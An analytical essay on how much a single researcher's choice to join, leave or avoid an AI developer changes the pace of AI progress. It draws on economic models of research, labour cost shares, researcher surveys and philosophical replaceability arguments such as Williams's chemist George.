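# How much one researcher's choices change the pace of AI development

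## What is measured when a researcher's choice changes the pace of AI

The counterfactual effect of a researcher's choice is the difference between what happens if she makes it and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a machine-learning researcher has an offer from a frontier developer, a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability of the day. If she accepts, the next generation of systems may arrive a little sooner than if she had declined, or on the same day if somebody else would have taken the job. Her effect on the pace of AI development (how fast the capabilities of the best AI systems rise) is the difference between the date on which a given level of capability arrives with her at the company and the date on which it would arrive without her.

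Only one of those dates ever occurs, so every figure for the gap between them is an estimate. The estimate depends heavily on what she would otherwise have done, so a figure such as "two days" means little without a stated alternative. If her other offer comes from a rival developer with as many chips and equally good colleagues, accepting has almost no effect on the field, however gifted she is. At a university she would have fewer chips for testing ideas, but she would publish what she found and every developer could use it. If she would otherwise have worked on AI safety, accepting shifts effort towards capabilities, though the line between the two is blurred. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts safety and security research as part of AI research and development, and some of that research, such as getting systems to follow instructions reliably, also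 makes those systems more useful. The effect is usually largest when she would otherwise have done no AI work at all.

The definition also concerns the best systems anywhere, so work that helps a company in fifth place catch up does not change the pace, at least until the leaders learn something from it.

### Five choices

For a researcher with one offer from an AI developer and one alternative, joining and declining have effects of equal size and opposite sign, because each is measured against the other. Resolving never to join, before any offer exists, has a smaller expected effect because it changes nothing if no offer would have come. If a student has a one in ten chance of an offer from a frontier developer, resolving never to work for one has about a tenth of the expected effect of refusing a real offer.

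Leaving a company does not fully reverse the effect of joining it, because a researcher's code and results stay behind and the company goes on using them. The company loses her future work and her knowledge of its systems, which a new hire needs months to acquire. She may also take that knowledge to a competitor.

When a researcher changes topic within the same company, the number of researchers stays the same and only the questions under study change, so a staff count does not measure the effect. Publishing or withholding a result affects only how many people can build on a discovery that already exists. A result that the leading developer keeps to itself can still make the best system more capable, but one left unpublished at a university has no effect until someone else finds it, so the effect of withholding it depends on how long that takes.

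### What a researcher can act on

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard economic model of innovation to AI. In the model, an AI system's capabilities depend on training compute (the computing power used to train it), data, and algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles if a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute. In the simplest version of the model, training compute and algorithmic efficiency are multiplied together, so doubling either one has the same effect on capabilities.

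A researcher mainly affects algorithmic efficiency. Chan and colleagues describe the work as a sequence in which people come up with ideas and decide which to pursue, design experiments (including writing code and assembling datasets), run them across many machines while watching for failures, and analyse the results, which suggest further ideas. Some of this is work on data, and the boundary between algorithmic progress and progress in data is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, through better filtering of training text and heavy spending on the material for later training stages.

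Training compute depends mostly on money and chips. It has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and a single researcher affects it only indirectly, when better systems bring in revenue that pays for more hardware.

She also needs experimental compute, the computing power used to try out ideas. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) instead uses a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute that year. The figures are hard to reconcile under one definition. Trial runs probably count as experiments in the first and as training in the second. A new researcher shares this compute with her colleagues,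 so her value depends on how people and experiments combine, which economists call the research production function.

### How fast algorithms improve

Cunningham and colleagues collect the main estimates of yearly algorithmic progress, which range from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 10. Some cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) found that pretraining efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year, while Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found 1.5 for small models and 2.5 at the frontier. For the whole training process, including later stages, Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated 3.5, and Ho's solo estimate in 2026 was 10. As a rough check, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

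The estimates are easier to compare as halving times. At a factor of 2.5 a year, the compute needed for a given level halves about every nine months, at 3 about every seven and a half, and at 10 about every three and a half. The highest frontier estimate therefore implies that compute needs halve about two and a half times as fast as the lowest does.

Some of the gap comes from scope, since an estimate for pretraining leaves out everything that happens afterwards. The rest comes from method, because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers subtract the effect of extra training compute from the rise in capabilities and treat the remainder as algorithmic progress, much as economists infer productivity growth from the output growth that labour and capital don't explain. Compute figures for models since 2024 are unreliable, and any error in them distorts the estimate of algorithmic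 progress. Chan and colleagues add that this method cannot separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data or of scale itself.

Scale also matters for individual credit, because the worth of an idea can depend on how much compute is available to use it. Chan and colleagues report a comparison by Gundlach and colleagues between the transformer, the network design behind present language models, and the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Cunningham and colleagues sketch an extreme case in which an algorithmic improvement raises capabilities only once training compute has caught up with it. In that case, a researcher who finds a method two years before anyone has the chips to use it has not made those capabilities arrive any sooner if someone else would have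 found it within those two years.

### Per cent, points and days

People state the effect of a choice as a percentage of the yearly pace, as points on a capability index, or as days of delay (negative if a capability arrives sooner). Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. One point on this index separates Claude Opus 4.7 from Claude Opus 4.8, and 16 points separate Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

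Converting between the units takes one more number. Across models, multiplying training compute by *e* (about 2.7) goes with a rise of roughly 6.5 index points. If efficiency and compute are interchangeable, then

yearly gain in points ≈ 6.5 × (ln *a* + ln *c*),

where *a* is the yearly growth factor of algorithmic efficiency and *c* that of training compute. With *a* = 3 and *c* = 4.5 the gain is about 17 points a year, of which 7 come from algorithms.

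If someone's choice removes 1 per cent of one year's algorithmic progress, the loss is 0.07 points. A field that gains 17 points a year gains 0.07 points in about a day and a half, so that is the delay at the end of the year. Taking 1 per cent of 365 days gives 3.65 days, which is too much because growing compute raises capabilities even when algorithms stand still. That calculation is right only if the 1 per cent refers to the whole pace of progress, not just its algorithmic part. Estimates often don't make clear which they mean, and here the two readings differ by a factor of more than two.

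| Yearly growth factor of algorithmic efficiency | Index points a year from algorithms | Delay from losing 1% of one year's algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.0 | 1.4 days |
| 3 | 7.1 | 1.5 days |
| 3.5 | 8.1 | 1.7 days |
| 10 | 15.0 | 2.2 days |

Every row assumes that training compute grows 4.5 times a year, and none treats data as a separate input. Estimates of algorithmic progress disagree, but the delay differs by less than a factor of two between the lowest and highest rates. If much of algorithmic progress helps only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, efficiency and compute are not interchangeable, and the conversion is less precise than the decimal places make it look.

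### Delays that fade and delays that last

A delay of a day and a half at the end of one year may shrink over the next five years, because a larger field makes up the missing work faster. For their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort (people and experimental compute combined) triples each year. If triple the effort gets through the same work in a third of the time, work that would take this year's field three days would take next year's field one day, and the field of the year after that about eight hours. The delay probably shrinks more slowly than this, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's efforts.

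A delay can also end abruptly. If the missing contribution was one particular idea, the wait for it ends when somebody else has the idea, though any work that needed it will have started late.

Other delays persist. A researcher who stays out of the field for a whole career adds to the shortfall in research every year, and nothing shrinks that shortfall if the field stops growing. A later product can also mean later revenue and so later chip purchases, in which case a delay in algorithms delays compute too. An estimate in days should therefore state when the capability would otherwise have arrived.

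The number of index points that a day's delay represents also changes with the pace of progress, because the same delay in days is a wider gap in points when progress is faster. Progress might speed up with no growth in people or chips if AI systems contributed enough to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for this to happen, each index point gained would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent, and they estimate the recent figure at around 9 per cent. That estimate relies on engineers' own reports of a fourfold gain in productivity, which they think is very likely too high, although they also think the rise in research effort per point is increasing.

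### Average, marginal and total contribution

"Contribution" has several meanings, and they can differ greatly for the same person. In a field of 2,000 researchers, the average contribution is the field's yearly progress divided by 2,000, or 0.05 per cent. The marginal contribution is what the field gains when one more researcher joins and everyone else carries on as before. If 1 per cent more researchers would raise the pace by only half a per cent (an elasticity of 0.5), the marginal contribution is half the average. A person's total contribution is all the progress made through her work, with no deduction for what others would have done. If she designed an improvement worth 2 per cent of the year's progress, her total is at least forty times the average. But if a colleague would have arrived at the same design a month later, the difference she made is one month's use of it.

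The marginal effect of a researcher's choice is the difference between the pace of AI development with that choice and the pace without it. Press profiles and prize citations usually describe a person's total contribution, and arguments that nobody matters in so large a field usually rest on the average contribution. When several people act together, their marginal effects do not add up neatly to their combined effect, so it is hard to decide how to split the credit.

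Measuring any of this from inside a company is also hard. Chan and colleagues suggest completed objectives, code contributions, salaries and personal compute budgets as signs of individual performance, but warn that collaborative work is hard to attribute to individuals and that a breakthrough can follow a long period with no apparent progress.

### How many researchers there are

Calculating an average per person requires a headcount, and the public figures are staff counts. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Its staff grew by about 170 per cent in the last year of that period, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI had around 4,500 employees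 in March 2026 and planned to reach roughly 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Financial Times figures cited in Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026).

Many of these people do no research. Chan and colleagues would exclude from any count of researchers everyone who builds products on top of existing models, along with business, operations, marketing and legal staff. It is unclear how many people this would exclude. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles made up 31 per cent of Anthropic's open positions, up from 17 per cent a year earlier, and 28 per cent of OpenAI's, up from 18 per cent. If the same share of Anthropic's 5,300 employees worked in these roles, there would be about 1,600 of them. That estimate is probably too high because the hiring push is recent, and it is rough because one posting may lead to ten hires or none.

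Whitfill and Wu had the same difficulty because their staff figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combine research and engineering with operations and product. They assumed that the ratio of research to operations staff stays constant over time. That may be adequate for their period, which ends in 2024, but the shift in vacancies since then makes it a poor assumption for 2026. A company whose staff has tripled may have far fewer than three times as many researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish the split between researchers and engineers, by seniority.

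Staff counts also leave out work that AI systems do. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. Since April, the company's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has been worth more each month than its spending on staff, excluding stock awards. Code is only one part of research, and people still direct and review Claude's work. But a human researcher's share of all the labour in AI research is smaller than her share of the staff, and nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

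The headcount measure estimates a researcher's effect from her share of the total number of researchers. The direction measure starts from the lines of research she opened and when others would have opened them, so even a perfect count of researchers would not be enough to estimate her effect this way.

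## Counting researchers by number: what one more adds

Measuring by headcount requires a rule for converting the number of researchers into a pace of progress. The simplest rule makes the pace proportional to the headcount, so if one of 10,000 people working on AI algorithms leaves, algorithms improve one ten-thousandth more slowly. This is correct only if computing power contributes nothing to research and no two people ever do the same work. Economists have a standard way of relaxing both assumptions.

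### The research production function

A research production function relates the rate at which new ideas arrive to the people looking for them, the equipment they use and the ideas they already have. In terms of yearly growth, the version that Whitfill and Wu apply to AI is

*g* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *F*(*L*, *E*)^λ

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *g* is its yearly growth rate, which is the algorithmic part of the pace of AI development. *L* is research labour and *E* is experimental compute. The function *F* combines *L* and *E* into research effort, and the constant θ sets the scale.

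The exponent λ measures how much the rate of improvement rises as more research is done in parallel. When λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate. When λ is 0.7, doubling effort raises the rate by 62 per cent, and when λ is 0.4, by only 32 per cent, because teams repeat each other's experiments or wait for each other's results.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Nobody can discover the same thing twice, and people tend to discover the easy things first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. If β is above zero, a field with constant research effort improves its algorithms by a smaller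 percentage each year. (Whitfill and Wu write the exponent as φ, which equals 1 − β.)

This form goes back to Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), in which labour is the only research input. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues examined it industry by industry in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the evidence, steady growth in fields from agriculture to semiconductors takes more and more research.

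The last symbol is inside *F*. Whitfill and Wu assume that

*F* = [γ*E*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ sets the weight of compute relative to labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. If labour becomes 1 per cent dearer relative to compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost uses σ per cent more compute per researcher. Above 1, compute and people are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Below 1 they are complements. At zero they work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, and a second driver for the same lorry adds nothing. At exactly 1 the formula reduces to *E*^γ × *L*^(1−γ).

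### Why the labour share equals the elasticity

Nobody outside a company knows γ or σ with any confidence. Cunningham and colleagues show that outsiders can use the company's accounts instead, if it spends its research budget sensibly.

Suppose a developer spends $300 million a year on researchers and $600 million on experimental compute. If the last million spent on researchers produced more research than the last million spent on compute, the developer would move money from compute to researchers until both produced the same amount. At the cheapest mix, an extra million therefore buys the same amount of research either way. Raising both inputs by 1 per cent costs $9 million and yields 1 per cent more research effort. Raising only the number of researchers by 1 per cent costs $3 million, so it yields a third of 1 per cent more. The elasticity of research effort with respect to labour is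 therefore one third, which is labour's share of the spending.

The general proof takes three lines. Let *w* be the cost of a researcher and *r* the price of compute. A company that minimises *wL* + *rE* for a given amount of research effort chooses its inputs so that

*w* = μ × ∂*F*/∂*L* and *r* = μ × ∂*F*/∂*E*

with the same μ, the cost of one more unit of research effort, in both equations. Labour's share of spending is therefore

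*wL* / (*wL* + *rE*) = *L*(∂*F*/∂*L*) / [*L*(∂*F*/∂*L*) + *E*(∂*F*/∂*E*)]

If doubling both inputs doubles *F*, the denominator on the right equals *F* by Euler's theorem, so the right-hand side is the elasticity of *F* with respect to *L*. This assumption loses no generality, because λ absorbs any gain or loss from scale. The elasticity of the algorithmic pace with respect to labour is therefore λ times the labour share.

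The result assumes that the company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. When a developer cannot get all the chips it wants, a chip is worth more to it than it costs, so the labour share overstates what researchers contribute. The share understates their contribution when the developer cannot find enough good researchers at the salaries it offers. Companies can also be wrong about what their researchers and chips produce. Cunningham and colleagues note that cost shares then still show what a company believes its inputs are worth.

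### One researcher in 10,000

For the labour share, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024) that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. This is the nearest public figure to salaries' share of all research spending, though the two are not quite the same.

With 10,000 researchers, one more average researcher raises labour by 0.01 per cent. With a labour share of one third and no parallel penalty, she raises the algorithmic pace by one part in 30,000, which adds about 17.5 minutes of algorithmic progress a year. When efficiency triples and training compute grows 4.5-fold each year, algorithms account for about 42 per cent of the total gain in capabilities, so the best systems reach a given level about seven minutes sooner for each year she works.

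A parallel penalty or a smaller labour share reduces the figure in proportion.

| Labour's share of research spending | No parallel penalty (λ = 1) | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 17.5 minutes | 12.3 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| One fifth | 10.5 minutes | 7.4 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| One tenth | 5.3 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The size of the field matters just as much. With 2,000 researchers instead of 10,000, the first cell becomes 88 minutes. Which number to use depends partly on how widely results spread. If the leading developer employs 2,000 people, keeps its results secret and learns nothing from anyone else, those 2,000 are the relevant field for its pace. If results leak within months, the field includes everyone who works on algorithms.

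These figures are for an average researcher, on an average salary, whom nobody replaces when she leaves. They also describe her effect on the pace of AI development at one moment, which is different from a lasting lead.

### Why the minutes do not add up over a career

Because of β in the production function, seventeen minutes a year doesn't add up to almost nine hours over thirty years. Each improvement she finds early is one her colleagues can no longer find, and the next one is harder to find.

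We can infer the strength of this effect from growth rates. When *g* is steady, β times the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency must equal λ times the growth rate of research effort. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so λ/β, which they call the return to research, is about 1. With a return of 1, a permanent 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms 1 per cent more efficient than they would have been, and after that they improve no faster than before. Estimates of the return vary by field and method. The central estimates that Tadepalli collects include 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models.

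If the field is permanently larger by one researcher in 10,000, it has 1/30,000 more research effort. A field whose effort triples each year grows by that much about every 16 minutes, so the larger field's effort is always about 16 minutes ahead of the smaller one's, and in the long run its algorithms are too. With λ and β both equal to 1, their lead at the end of the first year is about 11 minutes, well short of 17.5. If effort only doubled each year, the long-run lead would be 25 minutes. One person is a shrinking fraction of a growing field, so the lead that she alone provides is smaller still and eventually fades.

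The parallel penalty matters less over this longer period than the table suggests, because the growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β. If λ is 0.5 and the return to research is still 1, β is also 0.5. The additional researcher then contributes half as much at first and her lead approaches its limit half as fast, but the limit is still 16 minutes.

### Whether compute can replace people

When one researcher leaves a company with a well-chosen mix of inputs, σ hardly matters, because the labour share gives the elasticity whatever σ is. It does matter when the mix is wrong, when the change is large, or in the extreme case of fixed proportions, where the marginal calculation no longer holds.

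Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data from four developers: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. Their method follows from the cost-minimising rule. Researchers' wages have risen relative to the price of compute, so they measured how much the ratio of research compute to staff rose with that relative wage. σ is the slope of this relationship in logarithms. They allowed each company its own baseline. Their results table lists 27 firm-years of data, although the periods they give add up to 25.

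Their first model measures research compute as a quantity of computation and gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 when they allow for errors in the underlying data. By this estimate, people and compute are strong substitutes. The second model is based on the observation that learning about a larger model takes a larger experiment. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, times a constant for how well results from small runs carry over to large ones. This gives σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with the same allowance for data errors. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that people and compute are needed in fixed proportions.

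The two results differ because, relative to wages, compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Compute became so much cheaper that companies bought enough of it to reduce labour's share of spending, as expected if compute and researchers are substitutes. But the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than researchers' wages, and when experiments become relatively more expensive, labour's share should fall only if experiments and researchers are complements.

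Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the models. They consider the data for the first model better, but they point out that if that model were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed completely. Both estimates stayed qualitatively the same when they varied the details.

The data are too weak to give much confidence in either result. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they applied the one-third ratio from the press report on OpenAI to every company in every year. This is a particular problem for the second model, because it fixes the number of frontier experiments a company can run, and they say that model's estimate could be badly wrong. When a company released no major model in a year, they carried over the previous year's training compute. They took some of the wages from DeepMind's accounts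 and OpenAI's early accounts, and the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The data also cover only four companies, which all scaled up at the same time, so they offer few independent comparisons. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

If the first estimate is right, a company that loses a researcher can spend her salary on chips and recover most of the lost research, and no single departure leaves other resources unused. If fixed proportions are closer to the truth, the effect depends on which input is scarce. Her departure changes nothing at a company where experiments are already waiting for chips, because her colleagues use the compute she would have used. But if chips stand idle because the company has too few people to design experiments, losing her reduces research by the full one ten-thousandth, or 53 minutes a year in the example above.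 The 17.5-minute estimate then fits neither company and is at best an average over companies of both kinds.

### What researchers expect

One way to make up for the missing accounts is to ask researchers. In 2016 AI Impacts, a project that surveys machine-learning researchers, asked how much less progress there would have been with half the researcher effort. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all of the 2016 questions, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a very similar survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023.

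Answering "50 per cent less" to the halving question implies an elasticity of 1 in the production function, and answering "30 per cent less" implies one of about a half. With a labour share of one third and no parallel penalty, halving the workforce with the same compute reduces research effort by 18 per cent if σ is 2.58, by 21 per cent if it is 1, and by 50 per cent if people and experiments work in fixed proportions and were initially in balance. So a high answer may mean that a respondent thinks people matter a great deal, or only that she thinks compute is useless without them. These beliefs have opposite implications for the effect of one researcher leaving a company that is short of chips.

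Grace and colleagues also found that small changes in wording changed the answers a lot. Respondents put an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away when they were given a probability and asked for a year, but 34 years away when they were given a year and asked for a probability. We shouldn't expect answers to the halving question to be less sensitive to wording.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked instead about far more labour. In March 2024, its interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee. Each copy would have the same skills and think 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much research labour, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

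| Interviewee | Progress that would normally take... | ...would take | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years; 10 years; 30 years | 2 years; 4 to 5 years; 10 years | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years; 10 years | about 4 months; 3 to 4 years | 10 times; 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years; 10 years | 1 year; 1 to 2 years | 3 times; 5 to 10 times |

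Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times. Most of the five interviewees named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint, and one said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. For small experiments, the constraint is usually the time needed to write the code. But small experiments can mislead. One interviewee said that learning from human feedback may do nothing for a model the size of GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

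The interviewees disagreed most about how much better people could use the compute they have. One thought that choosing experiments perfectly would add little, since competent researchers already choose well. Another estimated, with very wide uncertainty, that assigning people and chips to the right projects would bring a gain of 10 to 100 times. If choosing better experiments can save that much compute, an extra person with good judgement is useful even where chips are short. One interviewee warned that adding engineers might slow the whole project down by creating more work for each other, such as code review, which would mean an elasticity below zero.

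A speed-up of 2 from 900 times the labour implies an average elasticity of 0.10, and a speed-up of 20 implies 0.44. Those figures understate the effect on algorithms, because in the scenario compute grows no faster than before and algorithms have to provide all of the acceleration. If algorithms account for 42 per cent of normal progress, the range becomes 0.18 to 0.56, which includes the cost-share figure of one third. This is weak evidence that 17.5 minutes is not wildly wrong, but returns probably diminish as labour grows to 900 times today's level, so the elasticity at today's level could well be higher than the average. The interviewers found all five people through their own professional networks and thought them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

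Imagining a company with slower, less skilled researchers leads to a higher estimate of how much labour matters. If a frontier company kept its chips, but its staff thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher were only as good as its present median, it would presumably fall far behind, perhaps to a tenth of its present pace. That would mean labour has mattered a great deal up to the present level, and it would be an odd coincidence if it stopped mattering at exactly the speed and skill that human researchers happen to have.

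Someone who believes compute is the bottleneck can reply that the slow company differs visibly from a real one. Its chips would sit idle while the staff wrote code, and nobody there would ask for more chips, whereas researchers at real companies ask for more all the time. On this view, those requests are a reason to think a real company could be close to the point where additional labour stops helping, so the argument doesn't have to assume a coincidence.

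History doesn't fit the strict form of that reply well. Training compute that grows four- to fivefold a year increases more than ten-million-fold in twelve years, and the number of researchers has grown far less. If people and raw compute worked only in fixed proportions, one of them would have become worthless long ago, yet companies still compete for both. The argument is much weaker, however, if what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments, because each one takes more compute as models grow.

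The thought experiment is about researchers' speed and skill rather than their number. When each experiment depends on the last, a faster researcher finishes the series sooner, but one more average colleague cannot shorten it. The slow company's troubles are therefore little evidence of what that colleague would add.

All of these figures are answers to hypothetical questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives reasons for caution in a report on its survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. But in an earlier METR study that compared people's estimates with measured times, participants overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. METR could check the public output of two of the seven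 people with the most extreme claims in the new survey, and concluded that both were overstating.

METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, a team would have to hire to replace them. It expected higher answers than to a question about how long the same person would need without AI, because several people have to coordinate and one person doesn't. The answers were not clearly higher. It seems that people tend to forget the parallel penalty when they estimate the value of extra colleagues, and this would also inflate answers to a question about halving the workforce.

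Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with both doubled. The answer to the last question would isolate λ. A better but more expensive method would be for a developer to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare what they achieve.

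### AI agents as research labour

So far *L* has meant people, but AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) now do some of the same work. Cunningham and colleagues relay several figures on how much, all self-reported by the companies that build the agents. At Anthropic, the lines of code that each engineer merges per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its model Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

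None of these measures research output. Lines of code are a poor proxy for ideas, and a hundredfold rise may start from almost nothing. They do show that companies now pay for a third research input, inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models. By the cost-share argument, that alone reduces the elasticity with respect to human labour. If a developer spends two dollars on experiments for every dollar on researchers, labour's share is a third. If it also spends as much on running agents as on researchers, labour's share falls to a quarter and the 17.5 minutes falls to 13. These dollar amounts are invented, because Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what developers spend on inference compute for research.

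But each minute contains more progress when the pace is faster, so a smaller share need not mean a smaller contribution. Tadepalli's model separates the two effects. He divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do, and assumes that the tasks are complements, so brilliant code does not make up for badly chosen questions. He departs from the standard model because it counts researchers in equal units, which implies that a large enough number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

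Suppose 10,000 human researchers work alongside agents that supply the labour of another 990,000. If the agents can do nearly every task, total labour is equivalent to a million researchers, and one human supplies a millionth of it instead of a ten-thousandth. One person's departure would slow the field by the same absolute amount as it would without agents, but the field would be moving a hundred times as fast.

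If agents can do only 90 per cent of the tasks, the outcome is very different. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, which is at the low end of the values that modellers of AI-driven growth use, Tadepalli's formula gives a research capacity of 550,000 and an elasticity with respect to human labour of 0.55. This is because all the humans work on the tenth of the work that agents cannot do, and the agents' progress is limited by how fast the humans do it. One human adds about 30 times as much research as she would without agents, and her share of the total falls only by about half.

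The share of tasks that humans still do determines which case is closer to the truth, but outsiders cannot observe that share. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 task categories and rated how far it has automated each, but it publishes only the totals. The gain will also probably vary between people. Tadepalli assumes that any human can move to the tasks that agents cannot do. If those tasks are mostly deciding what to investigate and judging results, the thirtyfold gain applies only to the few people who do them well, and an engineer whose whole job an agent can do is worth about as much as the agent costs to run.

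His model deliberately leaves out experimental compute. If chips for experiments are the scarce input, as most of Forethought's interviewees believed, the additional labour has to wait for the same chips, and thirtyfold is too high even for the few.

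## Who fills the place of a researcher who stays away

An average researcher in a field of 10,000 adds an estimated 17.5 minutes of algorithmic progress a year. This estimate assumes that nobody takes her place if she stays away, but usually somebody else wants the job. If that person is just as good, starts on the same day and would otherwise have done nothing for AI, the researcher's choice has no effect on the pace of AI development.

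### George the chemist

The best-known example of this argument comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged version of his 1973 work, describes George, who has just earned a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. He has poor health and small children. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

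The zealous substitute makes this argument stronger than the everyday "if I don't do it, someone else will". George's refusal would change nothing if his substitute were equally keen, but a keener substitute would speed up the research he objects to, so anyone who wants that research to go slowly has a reason to take the job. A researcher who turns down a job at an AI developer because she thinks progress is too fast could have the same problem. Such cases should be the exception, though, because employers usually offer a job first to the candidate they expect to do it best.

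Two years later, Jonathan Glover took up a similar case in a 1975 paper, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003). He imagines a scientist who agrees that his country should not develop chemical and biological weapons, but who works on them because someone else would if he didn't. Glover thinks this defence is very hard to refute for anyone who judges choices by their consequences. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much. Glover cites David Lyons's point that a full description of the act includes the equally qualified person waiting to take the job, and that under this description, asking about everyone gives the same answer as asking about one scientist.

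Glover finds it more promising to count the side effects of the choice. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can look for useful research to do instead. If he takes the job, the rival who misses out may not care whether his own next project is useful. A refusal on principle may also slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues. But Glover admits that for an obscure scientist with a family to support and no other prospects, the side effects may favour taking the job.

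Glover treats "my contribution is too small to matter" as a separate argument, and rejects it with a story about a hundred bandits who rob a hundred villagers. Each villager has a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice losing a single bean, yet all of them go hungry, and Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a researcher who shifts AI progress by a few minutes has a small effect, but not zero. The effect would be zero only if someone else would otherwise do exactly the same work.

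Williams objects that a morality which counts only outcomes ignores integrity, because it leaves out each person's special responsibility for what he himself does. Glover replies that other people may be harmed when someone refuses to do what he thinks is wrong. Neither position changes the estimate of how fast the research goes.

### How employers and other candidates respond

Whether someone else will do the work depends partly on the labour market. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, applies the textbook model of supply and demand to one person who enters an occupation. The same reasoning works in reverse for someone who withdraws.

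When a researcher withdraws, employers are one person short at the old salary. They compete for the remaining candidates, and pay rises very slightly. At the higher pay, employers want slightly fewer researchers and slightly more people want to be researchers. Pay stops rising once these two responses have together closed the gap of one person. The employers' part of the response is the fall in employment:

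fall in employment = *e*_D / (*e*_D + *e*_S)

When pay rises by 1 per cent, employers want *e*_D per cent fewer researchers (the demand elasticity), and *e*_S per cent more people are willing and able to do the work (the supply elasticity).

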